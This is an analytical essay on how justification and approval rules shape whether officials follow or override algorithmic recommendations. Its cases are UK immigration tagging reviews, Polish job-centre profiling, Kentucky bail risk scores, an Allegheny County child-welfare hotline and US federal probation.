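Suppose the tool recommends keeping a man on his ankle tag. The caseworker can agree without asking anyone. To move him to the handheld tracker, she has to reject the recommendation and then persuade the authorising officer, so both requirements give her a reason to keep him on the tag. Now suppose the tool recommends the handheld tracker. She has to record a rejection if she disagrees and get approval if she agrees. Getting approval is surely more work, so she might find it less trouble to override the tool than to follow it.

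If the caseworker enters that a vulnerable person's health justifies moving them off the ankle tag, she must also confirm that the request came from an official of Grade 7 or above, a fairly senior rank in the civil service. If she enters that the vulnerability doesn't justify the move, no official of that rank has to confirm it.

Ending monitoring altogether is the hardest outcome to reach. The tool could not recommend it, and the Home Office supplied template letters only for the other outcomes. Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case, it carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews. It kept 1,542 people on an ankle tag (87 percent), moved 210 to a handheld tracker (12 percent) and ended monitoring for 16 (0.9 percent). Officials must have departed from the tool's recommendation in those 16 cases. Nobody has published how many of the other 1,752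 decisions followed its advice, and readers can't work it out from the figures, which don't separate red recommendations from green ones.

Privacy International treats the 0.9 percent as evidence that human review was deficient. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the legal duty to monitor these people would keep the number low even if caseworkers reviewed every file carefully. The missing template and the approval rule are better evidence, since they show which decisions the Home Office made easy. Such an approval rule can be reasonable if wrongly relaxing someone's monitoring does more harm than wrongly continuing it. That justification depends on the harm from each outcome and has little to do with whether the tool or the caseworker is more accurate.

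It isn't certain when the Home Office stopped using the tool, or whether it did. In April 2024 it told the law firm Duncan Lewis that staff were conducting reviews manually with no decision support. In September 2024 it told Privacy International that it had discontinued the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made reviews more efficient. But in May 2024 it had written to another firm, Wilson Solicitors, that an official had entered a client's details into a support tool at a scheduled review. Privacy International takes this letter as proof that the tool was still in use. However, the date of the review is blacked out in the version it describes, and the letter would fit the Home Office's account if the review took place before August 2023. The January and June 2025 versions of the Home Office's bail policy still state that decision-makers may have access to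 such a tool.

### How the documents came out

The first public mention of IPIC that Privacy International could find was in a 2021 report by the Chief Inspector, which called it a triage tool. That November, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom of information request and got redacted versions of the privacy and equality assessments, along with the summary of the evaluation. The Home Office refused to release the training manuals.

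In October 2023, Privacy International asked again for the manuals, and also for whatever caseworkers see when IPIC makes a recommendation. The Home Office refused, saying that migrants could use the information to evade enforcement. An internal review upheld the refusal, and the group complained to the regulator in May 2024. The Home Office responded to the regulator's investigation only after receiving a formal information notice. On 1 October 2024, it released the redacted manuals, which contain the evidence that only rejections and holds need a reason.

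In November 2024 the ICO ruled that the Home Office could keep the remaining redactions, which include most of the reasons on the rejection menus. It accepted that people could use the hidden details to make their cases a low priority. In its notice, the ICO also repeated the Home Office's statement that IPIC involves no profiling, but Privacy International points out that the Home Office had accepted in its own privacy assessment that IPIC does involve profiling. The ICO decided only what the Home Office had to disclose, not whether IPIC complies with data protection law.

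Privacy International's August 2025 complaint to the regulator depends largely on whether a caseworker's click on "accept" amounts to a real review, because UK law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Privacy International wants the regulator to stop the Home Office from using both tools or, failing that, to make it comply with the law and tell people how the tools use their data. The complaint does not specifically ask for caseworkers to give reasons when they accept a recommendation. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. Privacy International's page about the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, does not show a decision.

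## Polish job centres: clerks who almost never changed the computer's profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change it if they typed in a reason, but they hardly ever did. The Polish labour ministry counted these overrides, whereas the Home Office has not published how often its caseworkers reject a recommendation.

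One of the ministry's aims was to give clerks less discretion. The law had previously given priority for help to groups defined by things like age or time out of work. Those groups covered around 90 percent of the unemployed, but there was money to help only a small share of them, so in practice clerks chose who got a training course or a subsidised job. The Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska recount in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that policy-makers criticised these choices as arbitrary and uneven across the country, and promoted the new tool as objective.

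### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

The tool was a questionnaire of 24 multiple-choice questions. The software filled in eight of them, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment, from existing records, and a clerk filled in the rest while interviewing the person. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The software totalled the points on two scales, one for the person's distance from the labour market and one for readiness to work, and proposed a profile.

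Profile I was for people likely to find work without much support, and it offered mainly job placement. Profile II gave access to the full range of help, including training and subsidised work. Profile III was for people with the lowest "employment potential" and excluded them from nearly all of this help. They could join two kinds of optional programme or use services from outside contractors, but few offices had either. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas for the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2 percent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 percent in II and 33 percent in III.

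Being wrongly assigned profile III could therefore keep someone from getting a training course. It could also be welcome, because profile III came with fewer duties and many people had registered mainly to get free health insurance.

### What a clerk had to do to change a profile

A clerk could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but to change it she had to type a justification into the system. A message highlighted in green reminded her that the system recorded all changes of profile. Every clerk in Poland saw this reminder herself, whereas the Home Office asks managers to report "too many" rejections.

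The ministry's handbook let a clerk change the profile if she sensed that a person's attitude didn't match his answers. Under this rule, the override was a check on unemployed people who might be lying as well as on the tool.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska take their override rate from a letter that the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015, which said that clerks had changed 0.58 percent of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), cite ministry data for the first half-year of profiling, when clerks accepted 99.4 percent of results. This is almost certainly the same count. In 32 percent of offices, nobody had ever changed a profile. About half of the clerks had changed at least one, so many knew how to override the tool but still rarely did. Clerks probably changed a larger share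 of profiles in later years, though still less than 4 percent.

### Why clerks left the result alone

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give lack of time as one reason clerks rarely changed the profile. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk responsible for profiling. The average interview in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. A justification that took two minutes to type would have made the average interview nearly 40 percent longer. But the hurry may also have kept clerks from disagreeing with the profile at all. At about twenty seconds a question, a clerk would often have learned too little about a person to suspect that the profile was wrong.

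The other reason they give is that the ministry could see in the software which clerks had changed a profile. It couldn't simply give them orders, because job centres belonged to local government. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska don't describe any clerk getting into trouble for a change. The reminder on the screen may have been enough to deter clerks, since those who left the profiles alone didn't have to find out what the ministry did with the record.

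Belief in the tool is a less convincing explanation. Niklas writes that for many clerks "the computer was a definitive decision-maker", which could describe either trust or resignation. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and points to policy and office conditions, including electronic surveillance. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional and technological factors, and argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental habits that make people over-rely on machines. So automation bias can't fully explain the Polish case. It is unknown how much the typed justification contributed to their reluctance, because every office required it and there were no clerks without the rule to compare.

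Some clerks may also have found the result convenient. In one office, staff saw people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A clerk there told the researchers it was "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of the profile III group, which left her time for people she could help. Offices also earned bonus money for getting people into work, so they had reason to concentrate on the easier cases. A clerk who wanted to move a doubtful case from profile III to profile II had to write a justification, and she had more work if the change went through.

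### Changing the answers instead

Clerks entered most of the answers themselves, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could influence the score beforehand instead of overriding the software's proposal. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that clerks worked around the tool without openly correcting it, and HIIG's article describes clerks who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. If a clerk changed the profile through the answers she entered, the system recorded an ordinary acceptance of the proposed profile.

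The questionnaire made some of this unavoidable. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work. Its 22 possible answers included neither homelessness nor a criminal record, although people often mentioned both. One clerk said that if she thought a homeless person's only obstacle was the lack of an address, she ticked "too much competition". If it was hygiene, she ticked the answer about lacking job-search skills and self-presentation. Another strategy was to keep asking questions until something on the list applied, such as poor health. Some clerks made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

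Other answers were conditional. A man might be willing to commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the clerk had to decide whether that counted as being ready to commute. He couldn't correct her because the ministry advised clerks not to show people the questionnaire or the possible answers. Some clerks skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer.

It is hard to distinguish interpreting an answer from steering the result. Suppose the clerk ticks the commuting box because she thinks the man deserves a training course. She may have changed his profile just as an override would, but without a justification or a registered change. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an override has a fixed cost, whereas reading an answer generously would have almost none. A rule that requires justification only for overrides can therefore lead clerks to express disagreement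 through the data they enter, where the override record doesn't capture it.

This may help the man, but it makes the tool harder to correct. The ministry studied the reasons for changes of profile in a report based on qualitative data from 2014, but it could learn only from clerks who had disagreed openly. The adjusted answer also stays on file as if it were a fact about him, so anyone who later tests the tool against those files will be using data that clerks have altered.

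Clerks couldn't control the profile perfectly because the ministry kept the scoring secret until a court ordered its release in 2016. After a few hundred interviews, though, a clerk could probably guess which answers led to which profile. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, an article on why profiling failed, writes that the questionnaire also began to circulate online, and that some unemployed people chose answers that would put them in profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them.

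### What a rate of 0.6 percent can mean

Imagine three job centres that each profile 1,000 people and record six changes, so the ministry's statistics show 99.4 percent agreement in all three. In Northtown, the tool is wrong six times and the clerks correct all six. In Southtown, the clerks think 100 results are wrong but write justifications only for the six worst, so 94 people get a profile that their own clerk disagrees with. In Easttown, the clerks would also have disagreed with 100 results, but they prevent 94 of them by carefully choosing the answers they enter.

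Poland was probably not like Northtown. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues examined the algorithm after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, won access to it in court. They concluded that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied their statistical model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had tuned it to put roughly 20 percent of people in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. The ministry defended the tool by citing a good score on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how consistently the questions on a scale go together but not whether they put people in the right profile.

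The tool was bad, but clerks may not have noticed its mistakes. In 2019 the same researchers asked one member of staff in each of 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong to them. Eighteen percent always changed it, 40 percent mostly did, 9 percent did so about half the time, 24 percent mostly left it alone, and 9 percent never changed it. So a third usually or always deferred to a result they thought was wrong.

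The survey is better evidence of deference than the override rate, but it doesn't fit easily with the idea that clerks often disagreed with the computer and the rule deterred them from changing its results. Suppose the average clerk changed 60 percent of the results she doubted, as the survey roughly suggests. If clerks changed fewer than 4 percent of all profiles, they doubted fewer than 7 percent. Perhaps most results looked reasonable after a five-minute conversation, or clerks had already adjusted the answers used for profiling when they expected a bad result. They may also have told the researchers that they changed results they doubted more often than they did.

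Agreement with the profile also does not mean that clerks were happy with the system. Flaszyńska cites a 2016 ministry survey answered by 327 job centres. Almost 45 percent said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 88 percent said that each profile offered the wrong forms of help. A clerk might accept that a woman belonged in profile III and still think she should have a training course. Changing her profile to get around the limits on help would then have meant describing her falsely.

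The ministry could have told the three towns apart by having a second clerk re-interview a sample of people without seeing their first answers or the score. Big differences between the two sets of answers would have pointed to Easttown. If the answers matched but the second clerk would often have chosen another profile, that would have pointed to Southtown.

### The court case and abolition

On 7 December 2016 the Polish ombudsman asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the system. Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), the full judgment in Polish, records the ombudsman's objections that people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile and that assigning one didn't require a statement of reasons that a court could check. A clerk had to give the system a reason for changing a profile, but the unemployed person had no right to a reason that a court could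 review for the profile he ended up with.

The minister replied that people could ask for a new profile at any time and that accepting help was voluntary. She argued that an appeal body would have to judge an interview that nobody had recorded. But the data protection authority pointed out that people who refused to be profiled lost their unemployed status, and it warned that the law didn't rule out decisions based solely on automatic processing. The government's position was that a human always decided. According to its memorandum to the later bill to abolish profiling, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the clerk made the final decision on the profile.

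On 6 June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister set the method of profiling by regulation, because the constitution requires a statute to govern how the state collects personal data. The ruling did not depend on whether clerks really made the decisions. According to the official English text, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the judges also held that the lack of a separate appeal was constitutional. They let the provision stand for another twelve months after the judgment was published on 14 June 2018.

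Parliament abolished profiling in an act of 26 April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. Flaszyńska attributes the decision mainly to the ruling and the ministry's own evaluation, along with criticism from the ombudsman, the data protection authority, the state audit office and campaign groups. One of these groups, Panoptykon, had attacked the system as opaque and discriminatory in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Job centres can now offer an unemployed person any form of help in the employment act. The software still includes a questionnaire, which the ministry revised without changing how the two scales are scored. Clerks can choose whether to use it and no longer have to calculate a score.

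## Kentucky bail: judges who must give a reason to demand money

Since June 2011, Kentucky law has recommended that defendants with a low or moderate risk score go home before trial without paying anything, and a judge who wants money first has to give a reason. Judges therefore have to explain being harsher than the recommendation, unlike Home Office caseworkers, who have to explain sparing someone an enforcement step.

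Money bail is a sum that a defendant must pay to get out of jail before trial. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Fayette County in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, he couldn't pay it, and he spent the next 83 days in jail. Kentucky bans the commercial bail bonds that people in most other states can buy when they don't have the cash. Even a few days in jail can make a defendant lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

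### A few words on the phone

A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews each arrested person and calculates a risk score. From March 2011 to mid-2013, the score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a past misdemeanour conviction added 2. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

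A man with a pending case (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) has 13 points, the highest moderate score. If he also can't show a steady means of support, he has 14 and is high risk.

Within 24 hours of a man being booked into jail, an officer phones a judge and describes him, the charges and the incident. The judge hears the risk level but not the points it is based on, and decides in a few minutes. The man isn't on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges.

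The 2011 law, House Bill 463, made two changes to this call. The officer now had to mention the risk level, which had previously been optional, and a low or moderate level now came with a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation either way. According to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), a judge could override the recommendation with a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

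The statute reads more like an order than advice. Under the section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes headed *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the court "shall order the defendant released" if he poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear for trial and is unlikely to be a danger to others. The court must also release a moderate-risk defendant, but has to consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. However, the section never mentions the score, so the judge decided how risky a defendant was. A judge who said "flight risk" was therefore also stating a legal ground for demanding money.

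The same section required written reasons for denying a defendant release through bail credit, but not for demanding money. A defendant earned $100 of credit for each day he stayed in jail, so ten days covered a bail of $1,000. If the judge denied him release through this credit because he was a flight risk or a danger to others, she had to document her reasons in a written order.

### Two theories and a natural experiment

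Organisations usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's decisions. Kentucky added a recommendation without changing the score, and the recommendation applied to only some defendants. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this to test two theories of why judges follow recommendations.

The first theory is that a recommendation gives the judge information. If that is all it does, the law should have changed nothing, because a Kentucky judge could already hear that a defendant was low or moderate risk, and the recommendation was based only on that risk level.

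The second theory is about incentives. If a judge releases a man without requiring money bail and he commits a crime, people will blame her. If the law recommended his release, she can point to the legislature, so the mistake harms her less.

Suppose a judge's loss is 1 when she needlessly jails someone and 5 when she releases someone who goes on to offend. If money bail puts a defendant in jail half the time, demanding it has an expected loss of 0.5, so she will demand money from anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. Now suppose the recommendation halves the blame for releasing someone who offends, reducing that loss to 2.5. Her limit rises to 20 percent, and she releases a man whose risk she puts at 15 percent without demanding money, though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

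Under McLaughlin and Spiess's model, Kentucky judges would face almost no blame for wrong overrides, because these errors are usually needless detentions, which nobody can identify as needless. In Albright's model, the pressure on judges comes from the protection they get by following the recommendation.

Albright assumes that a judge bears no blame if she demands money bail and the defendant pays it and then commits a crime, because the harsher choice looks right in hindsight. But in one of her examples, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Some critics said the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The protection from blame that money bail provides may therefore depend on the amount.

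### What judges did after June 2011

Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between 18 March 2011, when the state last revised the score, and 30 June 2013, just before it switched to another tool. House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out because otherwise the mix of defendants would have changed at the same time as the recommendation.

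About 90 percent of the cases scored low or moderate, but before the law only 32 percent of defendants got bail without money. The legislature recommended release for scores below 14, although a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Its choice of cutoff was a decision about how many people to release and didn't follow from anything in the score.

After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without money rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. The increase appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13. High-risk defendants saw no similar increase, so judges had not become more lenient with everyone.

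Albright then compared defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points are much like defendants with 14, but only the first group got the recommendation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often defendants just below each line got bail without money than those just above it.

| Line between | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Increase |
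|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Defendants with 13 and 14 points already got bail without money at different rates before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and partly because more of those with 14 points had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before June 2011, so Albright attributes the increase of 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. Only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points got bail without money, so 6.2 percentage points is a rise of about 40 percent.

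The 6.2-point estimate may be too high, because the law also required judges to mention the risk level, and some may have become more lenient because they were hearing "moderate" for the first time. The lower line in the table helps to measure this effect, since the label changes there but the recommendation doesn't. The gap before the law was 80 percent of the gap after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80 percent of cases, so only about a fifth of the label's effect was new. At the upper line, the label's full effect could have been at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). A fifth of that is 1.6, and subtracting it from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation therefore increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 percent. Albright put the rise at 50 percent in a March 2024 version of the paper.

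The range of 30 to 40 percent is less precise than it looks because it allows for uncertainty about the label but not for chance, and there were less than three months of data from before the law. The figure of 80 percent is also rough, since the 2.0-point increase at the lower line could be due to chance.

As a separate check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of zero, which means no past convictions, no missed court dates and no pending cases. A judge can see that such a person is low risk without a label. Yet the share who didn't have to put up money rose by about 15 points after the law, from 66 percent. It is hard to see what the judges could have learned about these people from the recommendation.

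### Cover, obedience or the need for a reason

These results are strong evidence against the idea that judges were only responding to new information about defendants. They don't establish that judges were thinking about blame, which Albright did not measure. She offers anecdotes, such as a school therapist who worried about liability if an algorithm rated someone high risk and "you're just going to let them go". She also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. That suggests judges respond to public scrutiny, but it doesn't show that a recommendation protects them from it.

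A judge might also have followed the recommendation because it was the law. The statute uses the word "shall", and some judges presumably obey a statute even when they expect no trouble whichever way they rule. Albright quotes a report that New York judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She treats this as a sign that the law gave judges cover, and it may well be, but a judge who disliked the law and obeyed it would also say this.

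A legal default may not be enough to change what judges do. Kentucky's code for the same year contains another section, *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond* (2011), under which anyone charged with an offence is released without paying unless the judge decides this won't reasonably ensure that they come to court. If that section was in force before June 2011, as it appears to have been, judges already had a legal default of release and still demanded money from about two-thirds of defendants. A rule about a named group, which an officer read out on every call, may have been harder to ignore.

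The recommendations could also have informed judges about risk in a way that Albright's first theory leaves out. A judge knew that "moderate" was riskier than "low" but not how likely a moderate-risk defendant was to miss court or offend. If she had imagined a 40 percent chance, she might have inferred from a recommendation to release all such defendants that the true figure was lower. This could explain some of the change among moderate-risk defendants, but hardly the change among people with no record.

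Giving a reason for an override took a judge very little effort. The Polish clerks had to type a justification, but a judge could just say "flight risk" to a court employee, who couldn't refuse the reason. That effort alone can't plausibly have changed the decisions in 15 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases. The requirement might still have influenced judges by making them notice when they didn't have a reason. Albright couldn't count how often judges gave a reason or which ones they used, because her data don't record what judges and officers discussed.

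In an undated, apparently later abstract of the paper, Albright no longer mentions liability. She writes that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", a phrase that would cover blame, effort and the discomfort of defying a statute.

A state could distinguish between some of these explanations by giving every judge the same recommendation but requiring a reason for overrides only in some counties. If overrides were equally common in both groups, the requirement would not be what affected judges' decisions. Distinguishing cover from obedience would be harder, because it would require finding out whether a judge who had followed the recommendation suffered less than one who had overridden it when a defendant she released committed a crime.

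### More people spared bail, few more people freed

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied the same reform and called it a disappointment. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent, but within a couple of years it had fallen below where it started. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points.

This can be consistent with Albright's results, because bail without money could become much more common while releases barely increased. Before the law, 63 percent of these defendants got out of jail, though only about 31 percent got bail without money at the first decision. The rest of those released must have found the money or had a judge change their bail later. When a judge stops demanding $500 from someone who would have paid it, that person keeps the money, but the jail population stays the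 same.

Judges also continued to override most of the recommendations. In Stevenson and Doleac's data, the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation for nearly two-thirds of them. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent of these defendants and others to almost none. Giving a reason takes only a second, so the requirement will not stop a judge who has already decided to demand money.

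The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky judges used the scores, that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them, and that more than half of the reform's initial benefit had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. If judges had become more lenient because the recommendation protected them from blame, it is odd that the effect faded while the law stayed in place. Perhaps judges followed the recommendation at first because it was new, then learned that nobody objected when they didn't. The change of scoring tool in July 2013 may also have contributed.

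Protection from criticism also helps only a judge who already wants to be lenient. Stevenson and Doleac make this point when they write that a risk score could give judges "political cover", which might matter a good deal in a state that elects its judges. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four American courts, similarly reports that judges cited the scores selectively, to make their decisions look legitimate when the public was watching. A judge who does this will cite the recommendation when she agrees with it and otherwise give "flight risk" as her reason for departing from it.

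Stevenson and Doleac found even less change in Virginia, which adopted a risk tool at sentencing in 2002 to identify low-risk, non-violent offenders who could avoid jail or prison or serve a shorter sentence. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted in this way went from 34 to 33 percent. Virginia used the tool only for people whom its sentencing guidelines had already recommended for jail or prison, so a judge who locked up a low-risk offender was overriding the tool but following the guidelines. Because she had cover whichever she chose, the theory of cover could still be right even though the tool's protection for lenient judges didn't lead to more diversion.

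The Kentucky Revised Statutes still contain the release rule, and the current version also requires judges to consider the pretrial risk assessment when they decide how risky a defendant is. A bill still in draft in December 2025 would make the release rules depend on the type of charge as well as the risk level (Kentucky Legislature, 2025).

### Who got the benefit of the recommendation

In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores. The Intercept described the same pattern in a 2019 study of Kentucky, almost certainly Albright's earlier paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and a sign of higher risk for Black ones.

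Two people with the same score can differ in other ways. The judge also hears the charges and an account of the incident, so the gap in overrides is not by itself a measure of prejudice. But judges had ways of knowing a defendant's race even though they never saw him. A name can suggest it, and in those years the forms available to judges recorded it. (The state has since removed it from them.)

Having to say "flight risk" probably does little to limit prejudice. The phrase fits almost anyone who might miss a court date, and the officer on the phone doesn't ask for evidence. A judge hears cases one at a time, perhaps days apart, so she could apply the phrase to a Black defendant and not to a white one with the same record without noticing.

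A stricter duty to give reasons might work better. Someone could record every reason and compare how often each judge gave it for Black and white defendants with the same score. To tell whether "flight risk" was the real reason a judge demanded money from one defendant, they would also want to know how many defendants who were just as likely to flee the judge had released on the tool's advice.

### When the recommendation to release disappears

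If a recommendation to release makes officials more lenient, removing it should make them harsher. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2024), David Hausman studied such a change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people for deportation. Albright reports that Hausman found release rates fell by 50 percent after ICE's risk tool stopped recommending release.

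The fall is about as large as the rise in Kentucky, and it is in the direction the theory of cover predicts, since an ICE officer who releases someone without a recommendation has to answer for it alone. But ICE also changed the tool's predictions when it removed the recommendations, so Hausman could not separate the two effects. Officers might have detained more people because the tool now rated them as riskier. They might also have taken the change as a hint about what their superiors wanted. Such a hint would probably influence an ICE officer more than a Kentucky judge, because only the officer has a chain of command above her.

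### New Jersey's written reasons

New Jersey's judges have to explain in writing why they depart from a recommendation. In *State v. Baker*, the recommendation was to detain the defendant, so a judge who wanted to be more lenient had to give reasons. In Kentucky, only a judge who wants to be harsher has to give reasons, because the only recommendation she can receive is to release the defendant.

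The number of people in New Jersey's jails fell steeply after its reform, but this may not be because its judges must give written reasons, while a few spoken words are enough in Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac offer another explanation, that New Jersey's judges owe their jobs to the governor, and both governors of the period championed the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges have to win elections. New Jersey also introduced its risk tool as part of a comprehensive bail law. The states differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the fall, if any, was due to requiring written reasons.

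## Supervisor approval: a child-abuse hotline and federal probation

A Kentucky judge could override a recommendation by saying two words to an officer who had no power to refuse. Staff who need a supervisor's approval, however, must take time to ask for it, and the supervisor can say no. If this requirement stops them from correcting the tool's mistakes, the organisation loses much of the benefit of having people check its recommendations. Evidence from a child-abuse hotline and from US probation offices suggests that many overrides go through anyway, including bad ones.

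### Wrong scores on a hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at the child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A statistical model calculates the score from public records about the family. If the model gives any child involved a score of 18 or more for the risk of being removed from home, the county flags the call as a "mandatory" investigation. A worker can still drop a flagged call, but only with a supervisor's approval.

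The county later discovered that database queries for facts about a family had sometimes returned zeros instead, so the model had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were several points off. Researchers could not ethically have shown workers wrong scores about real children on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see whether workers would notice the errors.

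De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 calls, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. They recalculated each score from the correct data and found that workers' decisions matched the recalculated score, which nobody had seen, better than the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the score should have been higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

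Workers could investigate those calls without asking anyone. They needed a supervisor's approval only to drop a flagged call. The county investigated 66 percent of flagged calls, so supervisors must have agreed to drop the other third, which means the rule still allowed many overrides. Of the calls flagged because of the fault, the county investigated 57 percent.

The gap between 66 and 57 percent suggests that workers caught wrong flags even when they needed permission to override them. But a 2022 follow-up by De-Arteaga and colleagues counted only 41 wrong flags in a slightly smaller sample, and with so few calls a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

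The follow-up used a regression to compare calls with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. It confirmed that workers made up for scores that were too low, but suggested that they tended to follow wrong flags. The odds that a wrongly flagged call would be investigated were about 2.4 times those of a similar call with a correct score and no flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as a hint of automation bias. The difference in investigations did not meet their 1 percent threshold for statistical significance, since one at least this large would occur about 2 percent of the time if wrong flags had no effect.

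The two results are compatible, because workers may follow a wrong flag less often than a right one and still investigate more of the wrongly flagged calls than they would have without any flag. The second result does not necessarily mean that workers believed the flag. A worker who could see that it was wrong might have investigated anyway to avoid a conversation with her supervisor, in which case the approval rule would have caused the deference.

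### Calls that lost their flag

The fault also removed flags from calls that should have had them, so workers could drop these calls without approval. If the need for approval had a strong effect, workers should have dropped many more of them. In the follow-up, the county investigated about 77 percent of the calls that deserved a flag, and the rate was much the same whether or not the flag had appeared. (The follow-up's rates are generally higher than the first study's, so the two sets of figures can't be mixed.)

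This comparison isn't quite fair, because the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low ended up with services more often than other families with the same recalculated score, so their calls were probably more serious and workers had good reason to investigate them. After the regression adjusts for scores that were too low, a missing flag reduces the odds of an investigation by about 20 percent. This reduction can't be attributed to the approval rule alone, since the word "mandatory" on a screen might influence workers even if they didn't need permission. To isolate the effect of approval, the county would have to require it for a random half of flagged calls.

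The fault also tested only one kind of correction, in which the model had used bad data and a worker could find the right data in the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers still had those records, and that many had learned to read them before there was a score. The fault provides little evidence on the harder question of whether workers can tell when the model makes a poor prediction from correct data.

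The county also got a smaller racial gap by letting workers depart from the score. Workers picked 62 percent of the calls involving Black children and 53 percent of the rest, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the tool had chosen the same number of calls by itself, it would have picked 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points. This is evidence against one argument for burdening overrides, which is that they let prejudice in.

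### Probation officers who raise the risk level

US federal probation officers supervise people who have left prison or received probation instead of a prison sentence. An officer scores each person on 15 factors, such as criminal record, drug use and employment. The total, from 0 to 18 points, places the person at one of four risk levels, which guides how closely the officer supervises them.

The officer can raise or lower the level on one of four policy grounds (a sex offence, persistent violence, severe mental illness, or youth combined with a long record) or for another reason that she justifies fully in writing. A supervisor has to review and approve every override, in either direction, whereas the hotline required approval only for the lenient choice.

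*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covers 58,524 risk assessments from 2012 and 2013. Officers overrode 9.4 percent of them, and 98 percent of those overrides raised the person's risk level. The table shows the share of people rearrested within a year.

| Level from the tool | Officer kept the level | Officer raised it to high |
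|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

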